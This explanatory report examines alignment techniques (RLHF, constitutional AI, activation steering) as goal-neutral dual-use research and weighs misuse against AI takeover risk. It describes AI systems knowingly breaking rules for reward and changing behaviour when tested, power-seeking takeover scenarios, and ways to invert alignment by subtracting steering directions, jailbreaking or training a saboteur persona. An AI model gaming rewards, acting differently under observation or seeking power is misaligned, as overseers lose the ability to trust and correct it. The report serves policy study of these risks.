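# Governing alignment research whose techniques serve any goal

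## What alignment techniques do and what dual-use oversight is

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as some person or group intends. Alignment techniques determine much of what a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude will do, what it will refuse and how it talks. Researchers developed most of them for safety, for example to keep a model from explaining how to build a bomb. But many are goal-neutral, meaning they work the same way whatever goal a developer uses them to instil or protect. A company that trains a model to put its users' interests first could use the same steps with different data to train one that puts the interests of the company's owner first.

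Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. An experiment that shows how a virus might spread between people can help vaccine makers prepare and also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. The US government has built up definitions, an advisory board and review procedures for such dual-use research.

### Three places to shape a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it in two phases, described in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). In pre-training, they run the network over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text from books, web pages and code, and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token better. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) notes that a model at this point continues a text fluently but may fail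 to follow instructions or to refuse unsafe requests. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further until the model answers as an assistant.

Developers can shape a model's behaviour before pre-training, during post-training, and while the finished model runs. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compared these three stages by the access and computing power each requires and by how deep the change goes.

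| Place | What the developer changes | Access needed | Computing power | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The texts the model learns from | The pre-training pipeline | Very high | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The weights | The weights | Moderate to high | Persistent |
| Run-time control | Instructions and filters around the model | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Superficial |

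If developers filter every text on a subject out of the training data, the model cannot produce that information unless someone supplies it later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes ordinary uses of filtering, which removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data. In post-training, Beam's developers trained one copy of the model at large scale for capability and a second copy on data about the principles it should abide by, then merged the abilities of both into the final model. This made the training on principles a separate module of the pipeline, with its own data.

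At run time, developers place a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not normally see, ahead of each conversation. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. Classifiers can greatly affect performance. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 scored close to its most capable model, Mythos 5, on tests where the safety classifiers did not trigger, but only about as well as an earlier model where they did.

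Removing a filter of this kind doesn't require retraining the model, but removing the effects of post-training does. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against picturing it as a thin layer over a neutral core. Even before post-training, the model isn't value-free, because the pre-training texts had norms and omissions of their own. Anyone who downloads a model's weights therefore gets the trained behaviour but not the developer's run-time filters, though further training can undo some of that behaviour.

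Some newer methods are applied between pre-training and post-training. Researchers at Anthropic have trained models on synthetic documents, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is, before teaching them the chat format. It is unclear how well values instilled this way last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites studies in which the effects persisted through later reinforcement learning and others in which they tended to disappear.

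### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and the program learned the goal from their choices. People had to judge less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

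The technique, now usually shortened to RLHF, reached language models in earnest with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
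2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted the model toward higher scores.

In the second step, the reward model gives answer y on prompt x a score, r(x, y). For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer A to answer B, training lowers −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when A scores well above B. The third step then raises the average of r(x, y) over the model's own answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that the first step produced.

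Neither expression contains a term for helpfulness or harm. The goal comes from the contractors' demonstrations and the record of which answers they preferred. If the contractors had reversed every choice in the second step, the same calculation would have produced the reward −r, and the third step would have pushed the model toward the answers they liked least. Someone with a different goal would use a less crude method. Ball and Hackemann point out that selecting annotators sympathetic to that goal and briefing them carefully is enough.

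Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model "to the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors were mainly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since most of the prompts came from them.

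Setting the goal also took little computing power. According to Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the imitation step and the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT together used less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3. Developers of current frontier models do much more reinforcement learning, and much of it uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of human preferences. The training loop is the same, and it raises whatever score the developer chooses.

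### Constitutional AI

RLHF still needs tens of thousands of human judgements, and a developer who wants to change the goal has to collect new ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with a written list of principles, the constitution. One of their stated reasons was to avoid collecting new human labels each time they changed the objective.

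Bai and colleagues' method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. For example, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model names an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify ways its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the wifi example, the rewrite advises against the break-in. The researchers ran four such rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, using a principle drawn at random from a written list of 16 in each round, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised answers.

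In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model, the feedback model, replaces the human contractor and chooses between them using a principle, such as an instruction to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, which plays the same role as the reward model in RLHF, on these machine judgements about harm and on human judgements about helpfulness. They write that the rest of the pipeline is identical to RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the finished models significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback alone.

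Here the goal fits on a page or two, and developers change it by editing the text. Bai and colleagues expected that the approach could also change a model's tone or personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a variant of it with eleven constitutions, each a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. One described an assistant with a deep love for all living beings, another a sarcastic assistant, and another a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

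For each constitution, a larger model played the character and answered a set of prompts. The researchers trained a small model to favour those answers over its own using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The small model then wrote 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself in character, and the researchers trained it on those as well. They measured the result by telling the model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, then having another model identify the trait. The loving constitution reduced the model's preference for traits such as arrogance. Training on the saboteur constitution with the same steps moved the preferences the other way. The experiment covered three open models from different companies, and the average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

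That is good evidence that, within limits, the steps do not depend on the goal. Maiya and colleagues did change the data with each constitution, writing new prompts to fit each character. In constitutional AI, a developer can also only instil principles that the feedback model already has the concepts to apply. And the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and were studied in conversation, where a manner of talking involves less than a goal that an AI agent pursues over days of work.

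Anthropic has since moved away from bare lists. Its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it sets out. Claude models use the constitution to write training documents, sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train later models. The text is free for anyone to use for any purpose. A developer with other aims could write an equally careful document and use it in the same way.

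### Two meanings of "dual-use"

People who work on alignment often call research dual-use when it also makes AI systems more capable. RLHF is the usual example. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and an improvement like that helps sell products. In a 2023 post, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner argues that alignment is itself a type of capability, since a very clever system that does not do what its owner wants is useless. He fears that alignment research will make larger and more independent systems profitable before anyone understands how to build them safely. By "bad" AI he means a system whose motivations go wrong, and a footnote adds that he does not mean one built by bad people.

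Outside the field, "dual-use" has an older meaning, which Steiner illustrates with nuclear technology that can be used to generate electricity or make bombs. Goal-neutral alignment techniques are dual-use in that sense. Ball and Hackemann call them "purpose-agnostic tools", and Bai and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their own method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". This report covers research that serves any goal, and discusses research that speeds up capabilities only where the two overlap.

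The distinction matters for policy. If the trouble with a technique is that it hastens powerful AI, it does harm even when every user means well, and the remedy has to do with timing. If the trouble is that the technique serves any goal, the harm depends on who uses it and for what, which is also how biologists have framed their problem. (Whether better alignment makes misuse more likely overall is a separate dispute.)

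### How biology oversees dual-use research

Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is the US government's term for life-sciences research whose results someone could readily misapply to do serious harm to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Almost any biology research could help a wrongdoer a little, so the words "of concern" restrict the term to the small part whose results someone could use to do harm with little further work.

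The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises because true information becomes known. A method for making a virus more contagious poses this kind of risk, even if the laboratory that found it never has an accident. Secure buildings and trained staff do not reduce the risk once the method is published.

The corresponding safeguard is publication review, in which someone checks whether sharing a result would do more harm than good before researchers share it. Researchers can also publish a result but leave out a method, or give the method only to vetted people, which is known as managed access. In AI, open release is common. Maiya and colleagues put their code, training data and all their trained models, including the saboteur, on a public website. Steiner thinks that doing research without publishing it has only niche uses, and that if a result would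 be bad for others to know, it is mostly better not to do the work.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use biological research. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus had made it deadly even to some vaccinated mice. The same year, anthrax sent by mail killed five Americans. A committee of the National Research Council then recommended a standing board where scientists and security officials would consider dual-use research together, and the government announced the NSABB in 2004.

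Under the 2024 charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members to the board, which also has non-voting members from at least eight departments and offices. The board gives advice and recommendations but cannot issue orders. The charter budgets only a fifth of one person's working year for staff and estimates about three meetings a year, though the board's own list shows 28 meetings between June 2005 and November 2024. Its best-known case is a dispute over two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus.

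The board's agenda now includes AI, but only as a tool for biology. A recent charge to the board covers ways to reduce the risks from computer models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and it explicitly mentions information hazards and controlled access to models. The board's remit is biomedical research, so it does not cover methods for setting a model's goals.

Goal-neutral techniques would also fit awkwardly into the DURC category, which assumes that reviewers can pick out a few unusual experiments before the results spread. RLHF has been public since 2017 and constitutional AI since 2022, and a developer who misuses either one follows the same steps as a developer who does not. Should governments and research institutions treat work on these techniques as dual-use research anyway, and would any of the oversight tools that biologists have built still work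 on it?

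## Whether better alignment makes misuse more likely

If a technique serves any goal, improving it also helps people with bad goals. But a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what anyone intends is also dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) asked whether work that reduces this danger increases the risk of misuse. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical future AI that is superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. They think the same tradeoff might exist for current systems, with less at stake.

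The argument has two premises:

1. If AGI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers intended, it may take control away from humanity.
2. If AGI is aligned, the people it obeys may use it to dominate everyone else.

If both premises are true, catastrophe could follow whether alignment succeeds or fails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that both premises describe serious risks, but they don't think that reducing one risk must always increase the other.

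### Misaligned AI and the risk of a takeover

The usual support for the first premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals, such as gaining power and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A misaligned system that could overpower humanity would therefore have a reason to do so under almost any final goal, because nobody could then interfere.

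The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin has objected that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to humans. They also expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", for which more resources are always useful. A goal such as "have fun tonight" needs only a limited amount.

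Another objection is that reinforcement learning may produce habits that different situations trigger, rather than a planner with a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is so useful that any system worth calling AGI would be capable of it. Training also selects habits that are useful, and these could include grabbing power. They concede that systems that have closed-ended goals or rely on habits may pose less risk of a takeover.

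Some evidence suggests that training does not give developers full control over a system's goals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get reward, and notes that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards a system's behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown. This supports the claim that powerful systems could be misaligned, though it is much weaker evidence that they would try to take over.

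### Aligned AI and the risk of misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit the second premise mainly to the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued for it in 2023. Friederich calls a system aligned if it always tries to do what its operators want. He argues that since AGI would be far more intelligent than any human, an aligned AGI would give its operators more power than any existing technology, including nuclear weapons.

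He describes three kinds of catastrophe that could follow. Operators could use the system as a weapon, which might be more destructive than a nuclear arsenal because they could aim it more precisely. A dictator could use it to remove every internal and external threat to the regime. Or a ruler could give the system more and more authority to deal with such threats, until the system was in control after all.

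Friederich admits that each scenario is speculative, but he claims that some very serious misuse becomes probable given enough time, because power may corrupt well-meaning operators and other people will eventually replace them. He borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which end when a change is complete, and state risks, which last as long as a situation does. The risk from misaligned AGI is mostly a transition risk and falls close to zero once developers know how to align such systems. The risk from aligned AGI is a state risk because it lasts as long as the systems exist.

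Friederich doubts that laws on who may use AGI, and for what, could keep this risk low. If a political leader ignored the laws, an aligned system would not resist, like a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the rules. He suggests that liberal democracies should instead aim for AGI that obeys no particular person and has something like the independence of a university or a constitutional court.

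### When a system serves everyone

Friederich's argument depends on how he defines alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use a more general definition, in which a system is aligned with some group, called the alignment target. The target may be the system's designers, its users, all humans or some other group.

If the system pursues only A's goals, it gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside A. Suppose one plan benefits A by 100 units and harms outsiders by 1,000, while another benefits A by 99 and doesn't harm outsiders. Even if the members of A hate no one, the system picks the first plan, and it would still do so if the harm to outsiders were a million units.

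If A includes everyone with moral claims, however, there are no outsiders whose claims the system could ignore, so the argument that alignment by definition leads to misuse fails. A system that served everyone impartially would not count as aligned in Friederich's sense, since it would not always obey its operators. Friederich notes that some people would call his own proposal a form of alignment in a broader sense, so part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means.

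Building such a system is harder than defining it, because people's interests conflict and someone has to decide how much weight each person's interests receive. The alignment target can also change after training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people with enough access can use the same techniques to overwrite a system's goals with their own, which puts even the original group A at risk. For this reason, they think the tradeoff may be more plausible in practice than as a matter of definition.

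### Static, dynamic and partial alignment

A system is statically aligned with A if its goals match A's goals now. It is dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match when A's goals change.

Suppose a government trains a system on its goals in January and decides in June to suppress the opposition. A statically aligned system still has the January goals and may not cooperate, while a dynamically aligned system adopts the new ones. Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more elaborate misuse. But static alignment can become misalignment as the government's goals change, which brings back the risk of a takeover.

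It's unclear whether current techniques produce dynamic or static alignment. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since its behaviour changes with the instructions, while training it on a fixed set of preferences looks static. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave the question to future research.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that static alignment, which optimises a system toward a fixed account of human values, is insufficient once the system gains new capabilities, meets situations that its training did not cover and acts more independently. If this is right, developers of more capable systems will have a reason to move toward dynamic alignment, which carries the greater risk of misuse.

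Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to attempt a takeover but too unreliable to use in a long plan of conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hope that research can find such combinations, but they warn that a very powerful system could be aligned well enough for a single catastrophic misuse yet too weakly to rule out a takeover. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), by Friederich and Dung, also questions whether alignment is binary or mainly a technical problem.

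### Who can misuse which technique

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reviewed several current techniques to see whether the tradeoff exists in practice. How much a technique raises the risk of misuse depends mainly on who can apply it, which depends on what access people have to the model.

| Access to the model | Who has it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Any user | Look for prompts that get around the model's training |
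| A fine-tuning service | Customers, if the developer offers one | Train the model on their own preferences |
| Weights and internal activity | Designers, thieves, and anyone at all if the weights are public | Replace the model's goals by further training, or use representation engineering, which alters its internal activity as it runs |

Training for helpfulness and honesty is part of alignment, and it makes a model more useful to users who want to do harm, even though these users mostly work against the developer's training. Training for harmlessness makes the model less useful to them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a system without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even with no harmlessness training.

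In their 2022 work on constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues scored models' answers to 64 prompts that invited harm, using a separate model trained to predict human ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. A model trained only to be helpful became more harmful over the course of training. Models also trained to be harmless, using human feedback or a constitution, became less harmful. They thought the model trained only to be helpful had probably become more willing to assist with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. Whether alignment training raises or lowers the risk from users therefore depends on which behaviours a developer trains.

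Designers can choose a system's goals, so they can build it to serve themselves from the start or retrain one that originally served everybody. They may do so under pressure from a government or an employer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat people who steal a model's weights as designers, because the thieves can do nearly everything the designers can. Someone could also leave a well-aligned AGI alone and use the published techniques to align a different one with malicious goals.

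Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their method makes it easier for designers like these to train harmful systems. They wrote that each step from prompting to RLHF to constitutional AI lowers the barrier to training a model that behaves as its creators intend. They thought the first stage of their method, in which a model rewrites its own answers, might be especially easy to use because it needs no reinforcement learning. They also worried that developers who collect less human feedback might release systems that people had not thoroughly tested or observed.

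Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their basic reason is that nobody can carry out a complicated plan with a system whose behaviour they cannot predict or direct. They call the matter speculative and note that they looked at only a few techniques. They argue from what each technique allows people to do, and have no measurements of how often people misuse models with and without it.

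Robustness research may be an exception. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, without choosing what that behaviour should be. This could block some misuse by users, but a perfectly robust system whose original goals were bad would also be impossible to redirect.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Alignment training already prevents a good deal of misuse, which is one reason to doubt that better alignment makes misuse more likely. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that alignment training will often lead an AI agent to refuse when someone tries to use it with malicious intent. A model without this training might help anyone who could get useful work out of it.

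Refusals prevent misuse by users much better than misuse by people who hold the weights. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to fine-tune an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Designers can also remove refusals or never train them in. Some models now refuse harmful requests even from their own designers, but only as long as the designers want them to.

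Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with a firm, lasting goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. Getting such a system is difficult. Training might make a system controllable before making it resistant to misuse, and many customers would not want an assistant that resists their instructions. Some safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that humans can correct their goals, but people who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

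This has become part of a wider debate over whether AI should be "obedient" or "ethical", the terms used in MacAskill and Davidson's *The importance of AI character*. A forum post, *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous*, argues that a system able to refuse a dictator would need such good judgement about human values that it would already be fit to govern. The human in charge would then be either redundant or an adversary. This inference seems hasty, because a soldier can recognise that an order to fire on a peaceful crowd is wrong without being able to run a country. But the post is right that relying on a system's refusals carries a risk, because it means trusting the system's values, and the first premise is about how those might go wrong.

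### Weighing the two risks

Even if better alignment makes misuse more likely, it could still make the world safer overall. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that it probably would not. Yum was writing about language agents, which use a language model to plan and act and may be easier to align than other designs. Yum weighed their benefits, such as cancer detection, against harms such as cyberattacks and surveillance, and judged the harms greater.

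Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replied that many of these benefits and harms will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment. Alignment should therefore be judged only by what it changes relative to a world in which AI research continues at its normal rate and developers adopt no alignment strategy. Yum's list also left out a misalignment catastrophe, the main thing alignment is supposed to prevent. Yum had suggested that misaligned systems often fail in harmless ways, as when translation software garbles a name, but Kirk-Giannini answered that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

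An invented example shows how the comparison works. Let T be the probability of a takeover and M the probability of catastrophic misuse, and assume that the two are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − T)(1 − M).

| Invented case | Takeover risk | Misuse risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement in alignment | 20% | 4% | about 23% |
| Better alignment | 5% | 12% | about 16% |
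| Better alignment, break-even | 5% | about 19% | about 23% |
| Partial alignment that does little against takeover | 18% | 12% | about 28% |

In the second case misuse risk triples, but total risk still falls by about seven percentage points. Misuse risk would have to rise from 4% to about 19% to cancel the benefit of better alignment. The last row shows the bad form of partial alignment, in which misuse risk rises by the full amount but misalignment risk barely falls.

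Nobody knows the real numbers, and the risks are unlikely to be independent. A race between companies or countries could raise both, for example, while an AI takeover would leave nobody able to misuse AI. The example also treats both catastrophes as equally bad. Davidson (2025) gives reasons to doubt this in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. A person who seizes absolute power may well be vengeful or sadistic, while current AI systems have absorbed many good traits from their training data. But an AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed, and the AI might have quite alien values. If a misuse catastrophe were about 1.9 times as bad as a takeover, the expected harm in the first two rows would be roughly equal.

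Time matters too, if Friederich is right that misuse is a state risk. A misuse risk of 1% a year would add up to more than the break-even figure after 22 years. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years. This is one person's estimate of the whole risk, and it doesn't show how much comes from alignment. Two of the three routes Davidson considers depend on instilling a goal, since they involve AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a small group. The third is exclusive access to powerful systems.

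### Whether alignment brings powerful AI sooner

A fixed comparison like this also leaves out any effect alignment may have on the pace of AI development. Nielsen shares Steiner's worry that alignment research hastens powerful AI. His example is RLHF, which helped make ChatGPT a success, and that success drew huge investment into the field. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the power that such AI confers, whether humans or machines wield it. If alignment brings that power sooner, it could raise both risks in the example.

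Nielsen also expects militaries and intelligence agencies to develop their own variants of the techniques that make consumer products safe, and bad actors to fine-tune models for themselves. These groups would differ on what counts as "aligned", and their systems might conflict even if each worked perfectly.

Some readers thought Nielsen was saying that developers should leave AGI unaligned. In a postscript he denies this and compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who probably needs more of it to reach the Olympics but would do badly by training for nothing else. This is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that alignment research does more harm than good. To show that, Nielsen would need to compare the dangers the research brings forward with the harm that less aligned systems would cause in the meantime. Ball and Hackemann also worry about misuse of alignment techniques,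 but they oppose stopping the research because of the harm less aligned systems would cause. They write that criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily without safeguards, and that failures will become more serious as systems act with less human oversight.

Nielsen admits not knowing what the full alternative would be, but favours work that strengthens governance and defences outside the AI companies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also put more weight on social measures than on narrow technical ones, because many social measures could reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. Their examples include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside experts to assess risks before a release, and making companies liable for harm. They don't think a rise in misuse risk alone justifies giving up on alignment, but they want each technical alignment paper to include a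 short assessment of whether its technique would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI.

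## Steering a model toward or away from a trait

Representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, is the clearest case of a goal-neutral technique. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can be enough to reverse its goal, whereas a developer who wants to reverse the goal of RLHF or constitutional AI has to change the data and train the model again.

### Finding a direction and adding it

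As a language model processes text, each layer turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space. For example, activations lie further along the honesty direction when the model is being honest than when it is lying.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, described a way to find such directions. For honesty, they gave a chat model true statements and told it to be honest in one run and dishonest in the other. They recorded the activations in both runs and subtracted one set from the other. Because the runs differed only in the instruction, most of what was unrelated to honesty cancelled out. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the direction that accounted for most of the remaining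 differences. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The honesty direction distinguished honest from dishonest runs with over 90% accuracy on held-out examples.

To steer the model, a developer adds the direction to its activations while it runs, or subtracts it. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first for honesty and the second for everything else. If the activation is (0.2, 1.0) and the honesty direction is (1, 0), there are three simple things to do with it:

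- Adding the direction gives (1.2, 1.0), and the model becomes more honest.
- Subtracting it gives (−0.8, 1.0), and the model becomes less honest.
- Erasing the trait gives (0, 1.0), which leaves the model with no lean either way.

The second number never changes. In the ideal case, steering moves one trait and leaves the model's knowledge and fluency alone.

When Zou and colleagues asked a model for a fact about the world, it correctly said that Mount Everest is the highest mountain. After they subtracted the honesty direction, it said the highest mountain was in the United States. Adding the direction made a model tell the truth even when it was instructed to lie. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding a fixed direction raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights from 35.9% to 42.4%. Computing a new direction for each question, from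 a pair of contrasting prompts, raised it to 54.0%.

### Power-seeking and immorality in text games

Zou and colleagues also tried to control power-seeking and immorality, using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games. Besides the game reward, it records how much power the player gains and how many immoral acts they commit.

For this test, they trained the direction into the model instead of adding it at run time. They attached small sets of extra weights and trained them until the model's activations on ordinary instructions resembled the original activations with the direction added or subtracted. The resulting models played 30 games.

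| Llama 2 model | Score | Traits strengthened | No change | Traits weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Power | 108.0 | 106.2 | 100.0 |
| 7 billion weights | Immorality | 110.0 | 100.2 | 93.5 |
| 7 billion weights | Game reward | 16.8 | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| 13 billion weights | Power | 105.5 | 105.4 | 99.9 |
| 13 billion weights | Immorality | 97.6 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| 13 billion weights | Game reward | 17.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 |

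All the power and immorality scores moved the way the researchers intended, but the effects were small and uneven. In the larger model, strengthening the traits raised the power score by 0.1, while weakening them lowered it by 5.5. In the smaller model, strengthening the traits raised the immorality score by more than weakening them lowered it. The smaller model also earned less reward when the researchers strengthened the traits. Two models and 30 games are too few to show whether the traits are generally easier to strengthen or to weaken.

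### How reliable steering is now

Later work found steering less dependable than these demonstrations suggest. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from question to question and was unreliable for many traits. Braun attributes this to some traits being too complex for a single straight direction to describe.

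Prompting often works at least as well as changing a model's activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts and measures of fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety. No method that changes activations made a model express a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without causing more side effects. Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

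The damage from steering can be modest in a bigger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) covers steering for honesty and compassion in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One method kept the model within about three points of its normal score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Another method made the model worse at conversation when used for honesty.

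Researchers have also used steering to repair models with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task such as writing insecure code. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), steering reduced the misaligned answers of a Llama model from 83 to 32 out of 115, and those of a Ministral model from 55 to 17. The researchers repeated the test with random directions and found that the particular direction mattered for both models. But when they used a direction from one model on another, a random direction had at least half as much effect. Some of steering's apparent success may therefore come from simply disturbing the model.

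Steering can also push a model toward harmful behavior. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering made recent open models, including one from the Qwen3.5 family, give harmful answers to requests they normally refuse, without any fine-tuning. The paper's side-by-side answers are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Nearly all of these experiments use open models, because steering requires access to activations.

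### The AI alignment paradox

Robert West and Roland Aydin think this reversibility is a general problem for alignment. In *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), they argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for someone else to align it with opposing ones. They published the argument the next year as an opinion column in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM.

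According to this argument, knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, and alignment training makes a model distinguish the two more sharply. Once that distinction is sharp and separate from everything else the model represents, someone can reverse it without changing the rest.

Subtracting the difference between a trait's average values in good and bad answers steers a model less reliably when the two groups of values overlap. Take an invented example with a single trait. Suppose a strongly aligned model has trait values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 when it gives good answers, and −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9 when it gives bad ones. The averages are 2 apart, and subtracting 2 from any good value produces a clearly bad one. Now suppose a weakly aligned model has good values of −0.5, 0.3 and 1.1, and bad values of −1.1, −0.3 and 0.5. The averages are only 0.6 apart, and subtracting 0.6 from the good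 value of 1.1 leaves it at 0.5, still on the good side of zero.

West and Aydin describe two other ways to exploit the paradox. One is jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get around a model's training. They cite a theoretical result that a long enough prompt can amplify any misbehaviour the model still has some chance of showing. They argue that training the remaining misbehaviour away sharpens the distinction that jailbreaks use.

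The other way is to have a second model rewrite the original model's answers to suit different values. An autocratic state without the resources to build its own chatbot could offer a foreign one through a website that edits each reply. West and Aydin argue that a better-aligned chatbot would supply better examples for training the editing model. They illustrate this with a ChatGPT exchange but give no measurements. Because the original model stays aligned, this method exploits its competence more than it inverts its alignment.

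West and Aydin mostly write that alignment "may" make inversion easier, but their figure caption omits the "may". They also call for more systematic research on the paradox, so readers can fairly treat it as a hypothesis.

### Are better-aligned models easier to invert?

The best support comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They studied six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each set, they measured how cleanly the activations for desired and undesired answers separated, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

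(distance between the two averages)² ÷ (variance of the desired group + variance of the undesired group)

In the invented example, this ratio is 300 for the strongly aligned model and about 0.4 for the weakly aligned one. The researchers then measured steerability, which is how much the model's preference for the desired answer changed with each increase in steering strength. The ratio and steerability had a correlation of 0.76. In a separate simulation where the researchers knew the true direction, the estimated direction was close to it when the ratio was high. Braun had also found that better separation predicts more reliable steering.

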